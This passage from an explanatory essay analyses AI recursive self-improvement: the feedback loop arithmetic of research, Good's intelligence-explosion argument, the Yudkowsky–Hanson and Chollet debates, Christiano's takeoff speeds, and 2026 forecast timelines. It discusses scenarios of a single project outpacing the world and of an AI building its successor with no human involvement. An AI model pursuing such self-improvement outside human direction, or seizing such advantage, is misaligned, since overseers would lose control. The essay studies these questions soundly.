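2. how much one more point of capability adds to research effort
3. how many points of capability a given improvement in algorithms adds

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, the loop still helps, but progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

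They used their rough estimate of 1 for the first number. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They based the third number on past models, whose scores rose by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubled, and assumed that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect. The loop is then self-sustaining if every extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, which roughly doubles it over 4.5 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

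Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required more than a ninefold gain.

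Like the later Slack polls, this survey probably overstates the gain for the company's research as a whole, so the true average is probably below even 9%. But the effect of each point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate the effect of the latest models.

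The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, as the highest estimate suggests, the same growth in research gives an *r* of 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which would mean that AI had already passed it. If they became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues give for training the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

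Even past the threshold, the acceleration might not last. If AI can improve only one part of the training process, the other parts limit the total gain, as when AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Code that already runs at half its chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest. Several researchers have remarked that such agents so far pick mostly the low-hanging fruit, the improvements that are easiest to find.

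An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. The loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms, where a program can often check the result, but they don't have to be good at running a hospital. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the effect on the rest of the economy grew slowly, although a method discovered this way might be useful elsewhere.

Fixed compute is an artificial assumption, because better models earn money and companies spend much of it on chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both this economic feedback loop and the research one, and allows progress in software and other technologies to help one another.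 In its simulation, AI took over all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

As in the table, infinite growth here means the model has reached its limits. The simulation also begins with the full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, and its second loop depends on people continuing to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

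## What cumulative progress implies for when highly capable AI arrives

A simulation that begins with fully automated research doesn't predict when anyone will build the AI that does the research. That depends partly on how much people must first understand about intelligence. If they need a complete theory of it, highly capable AI can't arrive until someone finds one. If they can build it by testing designs and keeping what works, the trends of the last few years are a better guide to when it will arrive.

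### Whether people must understand intelligence before building it

Evolution produced intelligence without a theory. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this should give engineers great confidence that they can produce it too, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from the premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do that, people can too, probably within centuries. People should be faster than evolution because they have some foresight and it has none.

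The argument assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, which strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers dislike reaching a conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and the details of Earth's history then matter much more.

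The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved memory and tool use on separate branches from ours. Our existence guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, on our own branch, so these repeats are evidence that memory and tool use were not very hard to evolve. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve neurons, which all these animals inherited, or to go from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

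The timing gives a further clue. Imagine that someone has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and that you hear only about the successes. In those runs every hard lock takes about the same time, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and the time left at the end is about as long again. Earth's habitable period is perhaps 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to go. If intelligence needs *n* very hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore

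(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

Suppose the evolution of human intelligence required several hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time Earth is habitable. If all of them did happen in that time, the chance that they finished with at least a fifth of it left, as seems to have happened, is 21% for seven steps but only about 1 in 70,000 for fifty, so there were probably few. The same model suggests that at most one hard step fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

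Shulman and Bostrom concluded that these considerations answer the objection wholly or moderately, depending on which assumption one accepts. Even so, the argument gives no date. To show why, they estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution on a computer. At any time, animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, and fitting a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than life. That comes to

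10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of this computation, since evolution also selected for traits such as better immune systems and digestion, but they could not say whether this would reduce the total by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

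Machine learning is a more efficient search that avoids most blind trials and starts from what people have already written. Companies have used it to build very capable models that they can only partly explain. This is strong evidence that building such models doesn't require a complete theory of intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that understanding is useless, because the builders relied on calculus, scaling laws and extensive knowledge of chips.

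I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designers would need to know more about the brain or about human thought. But he also thought they would not have to solve every problem of meaning themselves, because a very large artificial neural network could learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, as a child does. The designers would find the right settings by successive approximation. He was largely right about the method, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

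### Methods that can be extended

People could build a machine as intelligent as a person without learning how to build a more intelligent one. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

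Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has the same limitation. Beyond a certain point, a more exact copy is more like the original but no more intelligent. Engineers could run the copy on faster hardware, or study it and learn what to change, but then the extra intelligence would not come from better copying. A learning algorithm is different because people can improve it, train it for longer or give it more to learn from.

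Today's language models come from an extendible method, so there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. But it is doubtful that the method can be extended "easily", as the definition requires, because each generation of leading models has needed far more compute than the last. A method can remain extendible in principle even after the next extension has become too expensive.

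### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
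4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

The second step is hard to deny, and the third follows from the definition. Most of the doubt concerns the first and the last.

The engineer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much. He gave no calculation for this. The estimate matters a great deal because, by definition, an ultraintelligent machine must beat everyone at everything, while real models have become very good at some kinds of work long before others.

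The last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so we couldn't tell from a first success at self-improvement which one we were seeing.

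The thesis could also fail if intelligence and design ability do not increase together. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates the two. Chalmers did list this possibility among the ways his thesis might fail, and he offered a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". That version needs only an ability, such as programming skill, that helps a system create successors with more of it. Other abilities then increase only to the extent that they depend on that one. Chalmers found such dependence more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

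That version fits AI research better than the original, since models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer. Its conclusion is also weaker, because Chalmers applies it only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. An argument for a rise within weeks or months needs further premises about speed.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

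Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied some of those premises in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, later collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He argued that human brains, which do the improving, have hardly changed in recorded history, while knowledge and tools have accumulated. A machine that could rewrite its own design would use each gain to improve the improver itself, so trends from the period when brains stayed fixed would be little help in predicting what came next. He expected this process either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, because steady growth requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. If it accelerated, a single project might overtake the rest of the world.

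The research equation partly supports him, since steady growth lies on a narrow boundary. But runaway growth takes time to develop near that boundary. With an *r* of 1.43, ten doublings of efficiency still took nearly five years. A loop can therefore be on the explosive side and still leave several years for other companies to copy its methods or governments to intervene.

Hanson thought that most progress comes from a great many small innovations, each useful in its own setting and spread across an economy. A company that improves its own tools still buys nearly everything else from outside, and its competitors soon learn from it. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that planned to improve its tools in secret until it could take over much of the world economy. He compared it with Engelbart's laboratory, whose inventions eventually spread everywhere, although the laboratory itself never got far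 ahead of the rest of the world.

In Hanson's reading of history, farming and then industry each made the whole economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such change might let it double within about a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains.

The evidence so far is mixed. Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of separately acquired knowledge, and building leading models takes an enormous amount of human text, thousands of staff, and chips from an international supply chain. Several companies have also stayed within months of one another in capability. But one general kind of network has taken over tasks that once had separate specialist programs, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful general methods. His central prediction is about what happens once an AI system can run the whole loop of improving its own design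 by itself, and it remains untested because no system has yet done this.

### Whether civilization already improves itself

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, argued that recursive self-improvement is familiar and doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

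Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Someone with an exceptional brain who grew up 10,000 years ago could have done little with it. Civilization has long used its tools to make better tools, but he thought scientific progress was still roughly linear because bottlenecks appear, fields get harder and education takes longer. In his view, AI would be one more tool in this process.

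Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that this did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything players had worked out. He also objected to treating all feedback loops alike, since some are very fast, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon.

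AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes exceed human knowledge without inheriting it. But the rules of Go, like those of chess, provide a perfect evaluator. Nothing similar exists for choosing a research question, so the example applies to fewer cases than Yudkowsky wanted. Chollet's argument has also dated. In 2017 he cited the extreme specialisation of AI systems, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

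Chollet and Yudkowsky's disagreement about bottlenecks is more useful. Chollet said that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, but at most five times as fast if ordinary researchers had computers 1,000 times as fast. Both guesses assume that thought can replace a great deal of compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited extra labour could only double research effort.

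Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether progress is linear. Chollet saw steady advances in physics and medicine, while Yudkowsky pointed to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. They were measuring different things, and the choice of measure can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess, where players' ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains 100 rating points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year.

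### Weaker self-improvers come first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a simpler argument against a sudden rise. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one as soon as it is worth the money, so progress will already have sped up by the time the better one arrives.

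Christiano proposed a way to test this. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. His "slow takeoff" would therefore be an enormous economic change, and it would have large effects earlier than a sudden rise would.

Supporters of a sudden rise respond by pointing to human evolution. Over only a few million years, changes that produced a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's led to cities and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a modest shift in what it selected for could bring a large jump. But AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. Yudkowsky argued separately that regulation and habit could keep AI from affecting economic output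 much until very late, so the four-year doubling might never appear.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's claim about the order of events. Agents that edit their own scaffolds appeared years before any system that could manage a large training run. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training slightly faster, and in its November 2026 assessment METR found one company moving about twice as fast as before, with people still directing the work. Christiano's economic test remains open because world output has not come close to growing by 19% a year. A jump could still follow these early, weak self-improvers, for instance when AI takes over the last task that needs a person.

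### What counts as the "self"

People who disagree about self-improvement are often talking about different systems. An agent that edits its scaffold, a company that uses its models to train the next ones, and an economy that uses AI to help build chips all contain feedback loops. These loops differ in what they can change, and they vary widely in how long one round takes.

| System | What it can change | Time for one round |
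|---|---|---|
| An agent | Its scaffold | About four hours in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run |
| An AI company | Its models, training methods and tools | Months |
| An economy | Also chips, factories and power supply | Years |

The agent has the shortest improvement loop but can change the least, while the economy improves slowly but can change almost everything. This helps explain why Chollet saw a loop that had run harmlessly for centuries, while Yudkowsky feared one that might finish in days.

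*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, matters more than most mathematical models assume. A company has to finish training an AI model before that model can help build its successor, but the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next.

Suppose that capability *A* starts at 1 and that a system adds *A*² to it in each round, with rounds of one year. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after exactly one year. In the step-by-step version, capability has only doubled by then. It continues

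1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442,

which is extremely fast but always finite. If rounds can never be shorter than some fixed time, no rule of this kind can produce infinite growth by any particular date. For that, the rounds have to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for their total length to stay finite.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs work on making computers faster and run on the computers they improve. If they first double the speed in two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the entire infinite series takes four years. But if making a faster chip always takes at least three months, the first four doublings take 45 months, and after that speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year.

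So a minimum generation time keeps the rise from reaching infinity in a finite time, but doesn't make it slow. A company whose models take months to train can't go through hundreds of generations in a week unless it finds large gains that need no new training run. A sudden rise of that kind might come from scaffold edits or from changes to a model's weights after its main training. In published experiments, gains from scaffolds alone have tended to level off, but those experiments were small compared with what a leading company could run.

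### What current forecasts measure

Past forecasts of these events have a poor record. Chalmers lists Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky based his prediction on hardware trends and later disowned it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

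Recent forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. OpenAI gave its target in *Research acceleration*. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, listed its estimates in July 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a survey from April and May; superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

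| Source | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

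OpenAI's date is a goal set by a company with an interest in sounding confident. It concerns only AI research, so OpenAI can meet it without any change at hospitals, courts or power companies. To do so, its models have to take over the parts of research that people still do, such as choosing the questions. The date therefore depends on how much OpenAI's models help it build better ones, and on whether human judgment remains a bottleneck in that work.

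The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates comes largely from the difference in their tests. The weaker system has to do well on a set of language, mathematics and video-game tasks. The stronger one must also pass a long, adversarial conversation test and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Someone who expects software to improve quickly but robots to lag can accept both dates.

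The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much broader, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Its 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. However, the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

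The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explicitly includes feedback in its model. In December 2025 the group estimated that coding would be fully automated about three years later than under its previous model, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The group's forecasts also use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR put this at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Models would reach a working month around May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or around March 2028 if it doubles every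 seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025.

This calculation is easy to misread. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and completing half of a set of well-defined month-long tasks falls far short of running a research programme. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues regardless of the supply of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

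Others put more weight on feedback. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, AI that outperforms nearly every lawyer, teacher and manager could take much longer. It would need to learn things that people in those jobs have never written down, and to prove reliable in work where a mistake may take years to show.
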